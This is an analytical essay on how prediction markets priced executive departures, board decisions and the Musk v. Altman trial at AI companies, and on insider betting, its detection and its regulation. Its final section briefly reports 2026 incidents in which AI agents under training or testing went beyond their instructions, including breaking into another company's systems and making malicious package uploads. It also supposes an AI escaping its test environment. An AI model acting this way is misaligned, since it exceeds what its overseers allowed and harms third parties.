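There were public hints that Sutskever might leave OpenAI. When Altman returned in November 2023, he told staff only that the company was discussing how Sutskever could continue his work there. Sutskever then almost vanished from public view, and people online joked about where he was. A forecaster could reasonably have raised their estimate of the chance that he would leave within the year, but nothing suggested he would leave in mid-May.

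Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, resigned within hours of him. Three days later Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Several other people who worked on safety had left by then, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. No contract on Leike's departure or on the team being disbanded appears to have been trading beforehand.

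That same week, on May 17, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit agreements in which they promised never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and Altman's signature. OpenAI soon told former employees it was releasing them from the promise.

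There seems to have been no prediction market on the agreements before Piper's report, and it is hard to see how there could have been, since most of the people who knew about them had signed a promise not to disclose them. The best early clue came from Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign and wrote on a public forum that the equity he was giving up was probably worth about 85% of his family's net worth. A reader who wondered why anyone would have to give up earned equity to leave a job was close to the story, but it took a reporter with documents to establish it.

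The agreements also reduced how much outsiders could learn from departures in general. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of contented leavers say nothing in public and only 30% of those worried about safety do. Silence then triples the odds that a leaver was contented rather than worried. If an agreement raises the second figure to 80%, silence multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. Before May 2024, outsiders who didn't know about the agreements could reasonably expect some people leaving OpenAI over safety to say so, and they read far too much into quiet exits.

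### Murati's two surprises

On September 25, 2024, Murati announced that she was leaving OpenAI. The chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a research vice president, Barret Zoph, announced their departures the same day. Altman acknowledged that Murati's departure was abrupt. As with Leike's departure, there is no sign of a prediction market on it beforehand.

A market on Altman followed immediately. According to Struct's *sam altman out as openai ceo in 2024*, Polymarket ran a contract on whether he would stop being chief executive at any point between September 25 and the end of the year. The previous departure had already happened, so the question writers asked about the most famous person who remained. The contract drew 1,065 traders and $78,000 in volume, and Altman kept the job.

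Murati later faced a sudden departure at her own new company, Thinking Machines Lab, where Zoph was chief technology officer. On January 14, 2026, she announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, and within about an hour OpenAI said it was hiring him back along with two of his co-founders. An OpenAI executive said the move had been in the works for weeks, so a number of people knew in advance. Again, there seems to be no market price from before the announcement.

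Of the unscheduled departures at AI developers described so far, only Altman's in 2023 and Sutskever's in 2024 are known to have had a prediction market open in advance. Both markets were on Manifold, where anyone can write a question. For the other departures, there is no known forecast to assess. A newspaper that checked prediction markets for early warning of trouble at Thinking Machines Lab in early January 2026 would have found nothing, and might have wrongly taken the lack of a market as a sign that the company was stable.

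### Pricing Altman's next departure

Prediction markets have offered contracts on whether Altman would leave his job almost continuously since September 2024. When its first contract was about to expire, Polymarket opened another, which ran from December 29, 2024 to March 31, 2025, according to Struct's *sam altman out as openai ceo before april* (2024), and drew $84,000. Kalshi's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO this year?* covered all of 2025, with about $59,000 traded by April. Altman was still CEO when each of these contracts ended.

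The contracts' wording had improved since 2023, when a dismissal followed by a return did not affect the outcome of Manifold's contract. Polymarket's contracts paid out if Altman lost the job "for any length of time", and an announcement was enough to trigger payment. Kalshi's paid out if the chief executive changed at all, even to an interim one. Under either rule, Altman's dismissal on November 17, 2023 would have settled the contracts that day.

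Kalshi's 2026 contract stood at 20% in early March, according to Solflare's *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?*, a page where the cryptocurrency wallet company displays Kalshi's markets. Polymarket's price was about 25% in April. By early June, Solflare showed Kalshi's price at 16%, the latest reading with a reliable date. Kalshi's contract was still open then and can't resolve as "no" before it ends on December 31, 2026.

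A fall from 20% to 16% looks like growing confidence in Altman, but it mostly reflects the calendar. In early March the contract had about ten months to run, and in early June about seven. Converting each price to a yearly chance gives

1 − (1 − 0.20)^(12/10) ≈ 23% and 1 − (1 − 0.16)^(12/7) ≈ 26%.

Traders may have thought Altman's position slightly less secure in June than in March. Both figures are close to roughly 20%, which would have been a sensible guess in the autumn of 2023.

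The price may have risen sharply in between. Octagon AI, a service that publishes machine-written reports on prediction markets, recorded Kalshi's price going from 27% to 36% on April 27. A rise would make sense, because jury selection began that day in Musk's lawsuit, in which he was seeking Altman's removal. But the same report stated that OpenAI had dismissed Altman on April 26, 2026 and agreed on his return two days later. This didn't happen. Any change of chief executive would have resolved the contract as "yes", and it was still trading in June. The software had apparently moved the events of 2023 to 2026. This error makes the report a poor source for the 36%, although Polymarket's 25% that month is some support for a high price in April.

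The exchanges' pages need checking too. Kalshi's background note for the 2025 contract dated the original dismissal to "Friday, November 20, 2023", but that date was a Monday.

These are also small markets. By late April, Struct's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?* showed 364 traders, about $77,000 in total volume and less than $6,000 of liquidity, roughly the money available to take the other side of a trade. By comparison, Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. People will bet heavily on product releases, which happen every few months, and those bets pay out quickly. A contract on whether a chief executive lasts the year ties up money for months, usually for a small return, so traders scrutinize its price much less.

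### What the pundits said

Commentators made bolder forecasts than traders. The Forbes columnist Rob Toews predicted that Altman would step aside in 2026. His reasons appear in Manifold's *7. Sam Altman will step aside as CEO of OpenAI*. He argued that Google's Gemini 3 had ended OpenAI's apparent invincibility and made Altman's ventures in chips, devices and brain implants look like distractions. OpenAI would have to go public to pay for its computing, he wrote, and Uber had replaced its founder with a more conventional executive before its own public offering. OpenAI had also hired Fidji Simo, who had taken the grocery company Instacart public, as "CEO of Applications".

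This argument is better than most because it includes a mechanism and a successor. But it supports only a higher chance over a few years, and Toews gave no probability for the year he chose. Manifold's traders put his prediction at 13% in March, when Kalshi's contract was at about 20%. Those prices are consistent, because Kalshi's contract would also pay out if the board removed Altman. However, only 19 people had traded on the Manifold question, and its creator had promised to resolve it according to Toews's own judgment of the result.

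Toews also wrote that outsiders wouldn't know whether Altman had left by choice or been forced out, "and it won't really matter". The distinction doesn't matter for a bet on his departure, but it is the main thing that matters to anyone who wants to know whether a company's board can still restrain its chief executive.

In June, Jordi Visser of 22V Research went further, saying on a podcast, "I'd be shocked if within a year, if he's still running OpenAI" (Liverance, 2026, *I'd Be Shocked If Within a Year Sam Altman Is Still Running*). If "shocked" means a 10% chance of Altman lasting the year, Visser should have put the chance of a departure by December 31 at about 70%, assuming a steady risk. Kalshi contracts on that outcome had been trading at around 16 cents, which implies a chance of about 16%. Either the market badly underestimated the risk or Visser was exaggerating. His deadline is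 June 2027, so he could still be right. If Altman is still running OpenAI at the end of 2026, that will favour the traders' estimate over Visser's by nearly three to one.

### Huang's eleven days away from Nvidia

The closest repeat of OpenAI's November 2023 crisis came three years later at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. Nvidia has public shareholders, whereas OpenAI was run by a nonprofit, but the events were similar. Nvidia's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, left suddenly, and the board named an interim replacement and began looking for a permanent one. Investors and employees campaigned for Huang's return, and the board took him back.

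This time the scandal was public from the start. On Sunday, November 8, 2026, Nvidia announced an investigation into Huang, who had told the board of an intimate relationship with a business executive. US intelligence officials had reportedly identified her as a Chinese spy. Grigera Naón (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*, that by Monday afternoon Polymarket and Kalshi both had contracts on when he would leave. Polymarket gave a 16% chance that his departure would be announced by the end of the year, and Kalshi gave a 33% chance that he would leave before July 2027. Huang resigned that Thursday.

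Traders took the risk of a departure seriously. A 16% chance over the remaining seven and a half weeks is about 2.3% a week, more than five times the weekly risk for a chief executive with a 20% chance of leaving in a year. On Wednesday, reports alleged a second affair, with an Nvidia employee, which traders hadn't known about on Monday. The public scandal had given people a question to bet on and a reason to raise the odds, but they were still far from expecting a resignation within three days. By the time he resigned, trading on the date of his departure had passed $22.5 million, according to *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

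Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. Polymarket opened a contract on Huang's return, *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?*, at 4:17pm Eastern, less than four hours after Fortune reported on the betting about his successor. On November 14, the prices for its three deadlines were 5.8% for the end of November, 10.8% for the end of the year and 31% for the end of 2027.

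Support for him grew quickly. Two investment firms that held more than $2 billion of Nvidia shares between them asked the board to keep his return open as an option. Elon Musk headed a petition with nearly 180,000 signatures, of which about 9,000 were reportedly from current employees. That was a far smaller share of the company than the 97% who had signed at OpenAI, and the petition didn't threaten a mass exit to a rival. On November 16, Pringle (2026), in *Nvidia stock teeters again*, gave Polymarket's price as 12% for a return by year-end and 40% by December 2027. (The article's headline turned this into 40% of bettors thinking that he would return, which is a different claim. A price is the level at which buyers and sellers balance, and it doesn't count heads.)

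On November 18 the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said on Bloomberg's technology programme that Huang would not be reinstated, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia board rules out Huang return and searches for new CEO* (2026). The directors voted unanimously to reinstate him five days later.

| Date in November 2026 | What the contract asked | "Yes" price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | Huang's exit announced by year-end? | 16% | 0.71 |
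| 14th | Back by November 30? | 5.8% | 0.89 |
| 14th | Back by year-end? | 10.8% | 0.80 |
| 16th | Back by year-end? | 12% | 0.77 |
| 22nd, evening | Next chief executive? (Polymarket) | about 11% | 0.79 |
| 23rd, 5am | Next chief executive? (Kalshi) | about 16% | 0.71 |
| 23rd, early morning | Next chief executive? (Polymarket) | about 19% | 0.66 |

The last three prices come from *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11% on Sunday* (Grigera Naón, 2026), which concluded that the exchanges were "as much in the dark as everyone else". Their scores are about as bad as the 0.81 for Polymarket's 10 cents on Altman at his lowest point in 2023, and they stayed bad for longer. Altman's price had recovered to around 50 cents by Monday afternoon, a day and a half before the deal, because the staff revolt was happening in public. Huang's price stayed at or below 19% in these readings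 until Nvidia announced the result, then rose to 97%.

Before Sunday night, though, an 11% chance of a return was easy to defend. The chair of the board had just ruled a return out on television, and traders still allowed for the possibility that he would be overruled or change his mind. They were less certain than Dan Ives, a well-known technology analyst, who wrote on November 15 that "we see no chance" of a return. Treated as a forecast of 0%, his statement scores 1.00, the worst possible score.

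The price is harder to defend after Sunday night, when President Trump called for Huang's reinstatement in a public post. The biggest obstacle to a return was the suspicion of Chinese espionage, and the head of the government that would have to deal with that threat now wanted him back. Nvidia later said that the board had consulted senior US officials and was confident there was no national security risk. A president can't order a company to rehire someone, but a rise from 11% to 19% still looks too small. Kalshi traders had also thought such a call unlikely, putting the chance of Trump making one before December at 20%.

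That contract also shows that prices can be badly wrong even when the answer is already known. After the post, "yes" rose to 74% for a call before December and 83% for one before January. Trump had made the call in November, which satisfied both deadlines, so the two prices should have been equal. Some traders may have doubted that the post met the contract's wording, but that doubt applied equally to both deadlines.

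Someone apparently bet on Huang's reinstatement at the right time. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Demands Probe of Suspiciously Timed Bets on Huang's Reinstatement* (2026) reports that a watchdog called for an investigation into those bets.

### A new board and a new structure for OpenAI

OpenAI's two big decisions after the crisis were at least expected. The first was the choice of a full board to replace the three-man board that had taken Altman back. In December 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, most forecasters thought the new directors would not be in place by January 1. The few candidates they favoured were mostly Silicon Valley businesspeople, and hardly any were prominent advocates of AI safety. Alexander had wondered whether D'Angelo would bring in two directors who shared the old board's worries, and had bet on Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford.

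The forecasters correctly predicted when OpenAI would add directors and were largely right about what kind of people it would choose. In March 2024 the company appointed Fidji Simo, former Gates Foundation head Sue Desmond-Hellmann and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman to its board, and gave Altman back his seat. Outsiders could predict the type of director without inside knowledge by considering what kind of people would suit a company that badly wanted calm.

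The second decision, the restructuring, was harder. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have kept shares but given up control. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, with the nonprofit holding 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%.

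Outsiders had a deadline for their forecasts, because SoftBank could cut its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. But a January forecast that OpenAI would "become a for-profit company" that year was still open to dispute after the October restructuring, because the nonprofit continued to appoint the directors. A prediction market contract would have had to specify which change it meant.

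In January 2025, Kalshi's contract *Will Sam Altman be granted an equity stake in OpenAI this year?* was trading somewhere between 62.5% and 72.5%, with about $14,000 in volume. Reports had said since the previous September that OpenAI was discussing a stake for Altman as part of its restructuring, but he received none when the restructuring was completed in October 2025. Assuming he also received none in the last two months of the year, a price of 67% gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

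Traders knew when that decision was likely to come, but they couldn't see the private negotiations behind it. OpenAI said it had changed course in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could challenge the conversion. The January price reflected what OpenAI's leaders reportedly wanted, but the outcome depended on whether others would allow it.

### Musk v. Altman

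Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had a set trial date and public evidence. Jury selection began on April 27, 2026, Musk testified from April 28 to 30, and on May 18 the jury found for OpenAI, concluding that Musk had sued too late. Kalshi had a contract on whether he would win.

Most of the prices that circulated afterwards come from secondary reports, which give 45% before the trial, a high of 60%, 34% after Musk's testimony and 21% after closing arguments. The most reliable figure comes from Kalshi's own news site, where Gallagher reported that Musk's chances fell by about eight points over a few hours on Tuesday, April 28, to 53.5%, after he took the stand. The price must have been around 61% earlier that day, which supports the reported high and places the 53.5% reading after the peak rather than during the rise from 45%.

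| Stage of the trial | Musk's chance of winning | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before it began | 45% | 0.20 |
| Reported high | 60% | 0.36 |
| April 28, after Musk took the stand | 53.5% | 0.29 |
| After Musk's testimony | 34% | 0.12 |
| After closing arguments | 21% | 0.04 |

At its peak the price was clearly on the wrong side. From then on, every reading was closer to the verdict than the one before. The swings were also modest. By the test applied earlier to Altman's return, the squared changes in a well-judged price that starts at 45% should add up to 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25, on average. Here they come to

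0.023 + 0.004 + 0.038 + 0.017 + 0.044 ≈ 0.13,

against 0.47 for the Polymarket contract in 2023, where the average should have been about the same. One trial can't show that traders had learned restraint, but there is no sign of their lurching after each headline.

They may still have been right for the wrong reason. To win, Musk had to show both that he had sued in time and that OpenAI had wronged him:

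P(Musk wins) = P(he sued in time) × P(he proves his case, if he did)

A price of 45% could mean a 90% chance that Musk would win on timing and a 50% chance on the rest, or 60% on timing and 75% on the rest. The days of testimony about Altman's honesty bore almost entirely on the rest, but the jury decided the case on timing. A trader who thought Altman had come across badly but bet against Musk because the claims were old understood the case better than one who did so because Altman seemed trustworthy, though both made the same profit. The price of 21% is therefore little evidence of how traders judged OpenAI's conduct, and the verdict doesn't show whether their judgments of it were right.

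### Why a courtroom is easier to follow than a boardroom

A trader who followed Musk's testimony that Tuesday afternoon had much the same information as the nine or so jurors who would decide the case. Jurors are supposed to decide on what they hear in court, and the public could follow nearly all of it through the court's live audio and reporters' posts from the courtroom. By contrast, the directors who dismissed Altman were working from a 52-page memo that nobody outside their circle had seen.

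Courts also don't need to keep secret that a decision is coming. The public knew for months that a jury would rule on Musk's claims, so Kalshi could write a contract in advance and traders had time to read the filings. Their trading could not disrupt the trial, since jurors are told to ignore news of the case and neither side could use a falling price to stop it. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, a falling price might have alerted Altman and saved his job.

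Even so, the two sides could have settled privately at any point, and nobody outside the jury room knew how much weight the jurors would give the delay. That is presumably why forecasts still gave Musk a 21% chance after the last argument.

A known date helps, but it isn't enough to make forecasts accurate. Traders had one for OpenAI's restructuring and were still badly wrong about Altman's stake. The exchanges also get some public contests wrong. Grigera Naón noted that in the same month as Huang's return, they correctly forecast that Democrats would win both chambers of Congress but missed Democratic victories in the Texas governor's race and a Senate race in South Carolina. Election traders at least have polls and many past results to learn from, while traders betting on Nvidia had the board's refusal and one precedent, from another company whose board had also refused.

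## Do bets by insiders carry inside information to the public?

Anyone who knew how Nvidia's directors were going to vote on November 23, 2026 could have bought "yes" on Huang at about 19 cents and soon collected a dollar. A large enough purchase would have pushed the price up, and people watching it might have guessed the decision before Nvidia announced it. In principle, a prediction market can reveal a company's secret without a reporter or a leaked document.

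An insider's bet can inform the public only if a contract on the right question already exists and the insider could win enough to make the bet worthwhile. The contract on Altman leaving OpenAI before 2027 had less than $6,000 of liquidity in late April 2026, so an employee who knew he was about to leave could have won only about that much in a quick purchase. Few people would risk a job at OpenAI for $6,000 unless they were confident of not being caught.

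Outsiders must then be able to tell the insider's trade from an ordinary gamble. Suppose a contract's price implies a probability *p*. Among people who make a certain kind of purchase, a fraction *k* already know that the event will happen, and the rest are right as often as the price implies. After seeing such a purchase, an outsider should put the chance of the event at

*k* + (1 − *k*)*p*.

If *p* is 30% and *k*, the share of buyers who know the answer, is 10%, the chance rises only to 37%. If *k* is 50%, it rises to 65%. Outsiders can look up *p* but have to guess *k*, which insiders have good reason to hide.

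### The statement on extinction

One of the best-documented leaks about AI through a prediction market occurred in a market that used play money. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On May 20, ten days before the statement was published, a Manifold user who knew about the plan opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

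The May market started at 50%, and traders who hadn't heard of any such plan soon pushed it down to 10%. A user who worked in AI kept buying "yes" in bets worth about $3, but others kept pushing the price back down. When the market's creator started buying too, some people suspected he had inside information, while others feared he meant to resolve the market dishonestly in his own favour. Another user, who had seen the statement, the list of signatories and the release date, told two friends on May 23, and all three bet heavily.

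The Center for AI Safety asked the creator to delete the market. He sold his shares, took the market off Manifold's public listings and asked the site to delete it, but Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information. He also hid some comments and changed his username, which made people more curious.

Meanwhile, the insiders disguised what they knew. They filled the comments with jokes until some users believed the price was high only because of a meme, and a few agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply. One of the site's top forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but misjudged the timing, bet against publication in May, and lost. The price was still only 59% on May 30, when a signatory who had been refreshing the web page saw the statement go live. She bought until the price reached 92%. The organisers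 announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

Attentive outsiders learned from this market, about a week early, that a statement was probably coming. They would have learned more if the insiders had not been holding the price down. An insider profits by buying while the price is too low, so she wants it to stay low until she has finished buying. The people with the best information therefore had a motive to mislead everyone else, even though their winnings were mostly worth a few dollars.

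### OpenAI's dismissed employee and the flagged wallets

By 2026 people were making similar bets with real money. In February WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over trades on prediction markets. OpenAI found the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The company didn't name the employee or say what the trades were.

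WIRED also drew on an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which had flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets (cryptocurrency accounts) as possible insider bets on OpenAI. Anyone can see what a wallet has bought, but not who owns it. No public information links the dismissed employee to any of the 60 wallets.

According to TradeInformer's *Unusual Whales launches insider trading tool for prediction markets*, the company's software looks for new accounts that make large, concentrated bets at unusual times. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A big news story attracts new customers, who may care about only one company, and people often bet on an event when it seems close. The total of 77 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many similar bets lost. Unusual Whales also had a commercial interest in finding suspects. Kirui (2026), in *Unusual Whales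 Extends Insider Radar to Prediction Markets*, describes the tool as a product for retail traders, launched in partnership with Polymarket, that helps them "spot potential insiders" and follow large trades.

Two days after Altman's dismissal, one flagged wallet, then newly created, bet on his return. It made more than $16,000 and then stopped betting, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The bet didn't require inside knowledge. By that Sunday the press was already reporting on talks about his return, and "yes" was probably above 50 cents for part of the day. Even insiders had little certainty, because nobody had yet decided the outcome. The wallet's age is also weak evidence of insider trading, since Polymarket had opened its Altman contracts only that weekend.

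The profit also matches that of the China-based investor in CoinDesk's story, who had put in about $30,000 at an average of 65 cents. Once the contracts paid a dollar each, that position would have earned

$30,000 × (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ $16,150.

This could be a coincidence. If it is the same person, the suspected insider bought mostly when market prices already put the chance of Altman's return above 50%.

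The bets on OpenAI's web browser are much harder to explain innocently. Gizmodo reports that 13 wallets with no previous activity, all opened within 40 hours of the browser's unveiling in October 2025, staked a total of $309,486 on the browser's launch date. Reuters had reported in July that a browser was coming, but the exact date was still secret. The average stake was nearly $24,000, an odd amount for so many newcomers to risk on one date. Still, the 13 wallets may belong to far fewer than 13 people, and some of their owners may have been copying others.

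Observers noticed at least one browser bet as it happened. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes a new wallet that bet $40,000 on a launch by the end of October and made $7,000. Polysights, which makes analysis software for Polymarket, spotted the trade and posted it on X as a possible insider's. But that return means the buyer paid an average of about 85 cents per contract. Traders already thought a launch that month was very likely, so the public learned only that it was slightly more likely.

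The low profit margin also matters for judging Polysights' record. Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that its flagged trades win roughly 85% of the time. That would be impressive for contracts bought at 30 cents, but someone who copied trades at 85 cents would only break even at that rate.

Suspected insider bets have repeatedly concerned launch dates. In December 2025 The Information reported that a handful of accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by December 13. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. In the largest alleged case at an AI developer, federal prosecutors accuse a Google software engineer of risking about $2.75 million on markets related to the company's confidential data and making about $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* from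 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026) explains that he allegedly bet on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings. No court has yet tested these allegations.

### How much informed trading researchers can detect

Researchers have tried to find such trades across the whole of Polymarket. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of a wallet and a market on five signs:

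- the size of the bet compared with other people's
- its size compared with the trader's own earlier bets
- its profit
- how soon before the event the trader made it
- how one-sided the trader's position was

The 210,718 flagged pairs won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million more than expected. That averages about $680 per pair, so most of the flagged traders did not make large sums.

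The win rate gives a rough idea of *k*, the share of flagged traders who knew the answer. If those who didn't know won half the time, then 0.699 = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.5, which gives *k* ≈ 40%. If they won 60% of the time, *k* falls to about 25%. Either way, most of the flagged pairs would be innocent. Mitts and Ofir also used profit as one of the signs for choosing the pairs, so a high win rate is partly built in and the true share could be lower. They accept that they may be seeing unlikely coincidences, or trades that offset losing bets elsewhere.

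"Informed" trading also includes a lot of trading based on honest research. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts said he would also count the county-by-county models that some traders built for the 2024 election as non-public information. Researchers at London Business School and Yale found that only 3.14% of Polymarket's 1.72 million accounts showed real skill, and that these accounts drove much of the site's accuracy. *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that the 1,950 suspected insiders, about 0.1% of accounts, moved prices faster but only around isolated events, so the site's everyday accuracy doesn't seem to depend on them.

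Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, measures leakage market by market, as the share of the total price movement that happened before the news:

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final outcome − opening price).

A score of 0 means the price gave no advance warning, and 1 means it had already reached the right answer. In the May 2023 extinction-statement market, the score is (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.18. Measured from the 10% low soon after the opening, it is 0.54. The score depends on the chosen starting point and also on the time chosen for the news. Nechepurenko could compute a version of it for only 88 of 12,708 markets where insider trading was plausible, and only 12 of those gave stable results when the time of the news was shifted slightly. Only one of 32 markets from publicly documented insider cases qualified. Many of the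 others depended on words such as "strike" or "custody", which left it unclear when the event had happened.

The strongest statistical sign of insider trading comes from military markets. In *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, looked at bets of at least $2,500 on contracts priced at 35 cents or less. More than half of these bets won, when at most 35% should have if the prices were right. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for AI companies.

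In a later analysis, the same nonprofit found that professional traders and automated wallets appear to copy likely insiders. Copying makes a leak more visible because it moves the price further, but it also makes trading volume misleading, since ten purchases may reflect one person's knowledge and nine other people's guess that this person knows something. Jia (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, built a system to copy profitable Polymarket wallets in real time, but found that the wallets behaved very differently from one another and that their returns were hard to reproduce.

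### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, used to defend insider bets openly. Gizmodo quotes him telling Axios in 2025 that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". If prices are meant to inform people who don't trade, an exchange has the least reason to exclude the best-informed traders.

The legal scholars Jonathan Macey of Yale and Luca Enriques of Bocconi accept part of this argument. In a 2026 working paper, they argue that prediction markets serve a different purpose from stock markets and don't need the same insider trading rules. *Guidance For Use Of Prediction Markets* (Edelstein, 2026) quotes them as writing that "lawfully informed traders should remain free to trade". But they also want to ban contracts whose outcomes traders can manipulate, and those could include many contracts on AI companies.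 An employee might be able to delay a launch by a day, and a few directors can remove a chief executive.

The most worrying objection for safety is that insiders would have an incentive to cause the event they bet on. If a contract paid out when a developer's AI system escaped its test environment, an engineer who had bet "yes" would profit from leaving a weakness unfixed. The more familiar objections concern fairness and confidentiality. Insiders win money from traders who didn't realise they were betting against someone who knew the answer, and if enough of them find out, they will stop trading. Organisations that suffer leaks also tend to tell fewer people what they are doing. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, thought an early leak of the 2023 statement would have left the public worse informed, because the group might not have had press material ready.

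Another weakness of Coplan's defence is that it treats a bet as a way to divulge information. A bet reveals information slowly and only in part, and the bettor gains from secrecy until she has finished buying. The insiders on Manifold could have told everyone what they knew on May 23, but they made jokes instead. The public's benefit from learning a launch date two days early does not easily justify breaking a confidence to make money on it.

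### Rules and enforcement

US law has no general ban on betting with inside information. The main federal provision is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi and similar exchanges. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that simply having non-public information doesn't make a trade illegal under the rule. A trader generally breaks it by deceptively obtaining or using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who has promised to keep a launch date secret has such a duty, but someone who works out the date from public clues does not. Exchanges' own rules can be stricter than the law.

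In April 2026, prosecutors charged a US Army master sergeant with using classified information about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Prosecutors charged the Google engineer in May. In September, an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

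The exchanges have also become stricter about insider trading. Chepkova (2026) reported in *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* that Kalshi banned two traders in February 2026, one of them a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, and that by August it was checking people's employment before letting them into certain markets. In October, Kalshi was examining even a handful of small winning bets on the next White House press secretary, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*.

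In June the CFTC proposed a framework under which it would consider, among other things, whether a contract risks "information leakage or insider misuse", according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets*. A bill in Congress, H.R. 7004, would stop federal officials and congressional staff from trading on what they learn at work, but it would not cover the staff of AI companies. Regulators also have limited reach because an estimated $34 billion a year of US trading takes place offshore, according to Chepkova's *Inside the Prediction Markets* (2026).

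Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). But transparency exposes the trades more than the people making them. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* notes that tracing the money often leads to a company holding funds for thousands of customers, and only a subpoena can reveal which customer placed the bet. Mitts thinks most informed trading is very hard or impossible to prove, and that the soldier was an exception because he had used a personal email address. He expects employers' own rules to work best. If they do, fewer insiders will bet, and a stable price will be weaker evidence that nothing is happening inside a company.

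### Why launch dates leak and safety failures don't

None of the suspicious bets on AI companies made public so far seems to have revealed a safety-relevant internal event. The bets were about products, search rankings and executives' jobs. The extinction statement was about the danger of AI, but the secret was when it would be published.

The reason is probably that companies can keep some events quiet but not others. A company has to tell the public when it launches a browser, so an insider who knows the date can count on being paid. It may be able to hide a safety failure, though, and a contract on one pays only if the failure becomes public before the deadline. For example, suppose a contract trading at 10 cents pays a dollar if a developer admits to a containment failure by the end of the year. An engineer knows that a failure has already happened but that her managers plan to say nothing,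 and she puts the chance of an admission at 4%. Her profitable bet is "no", which pushes the price down and leads outsiders to conclude that a failure has become less likely.

She could instead buy "yes" and then give the story to a reporter, which would make the bet pay. But she would have to keep quiet until she had finished buying, so the public would learn of the failure later than if she had spoken up right away. She would also be easier to discredit once people learned about the bet, and a protected reporting channel probably wouldn't cover the trade. The exchange might not even list the contract, because it would be vulnerable to leakage and insider misuse, which the CFTC has proposed to consider.

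## Who first noticed the safety incidents of 2026?

In 2026 the public learned that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had repeatedly gone beyond their instructions while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing them. In the worst case, agents broke into another company's systems. The developers or the owners of the affected sites usually noticed first. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, noticed one case first, and other independent researchers traced two more to OpenAI. No trader, forecaster or commentator is known to have noticed any of the incidents first.

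The table counts each disclosure lag from the day the activity began to the day the public learned which company's agents were apparently responsible.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed first | Disclosure lag | What outsiders were saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uploads to RubyGems, a public store of code | May 11 | RubyGems staff, by the next day | 123 days | RubyGems announced an attack but didn't name an attacker |
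| Agents trade answers on a German wiki | May 24 | The wiki's moderators, who deleted pages | 103 days | No public discussion known before late August |
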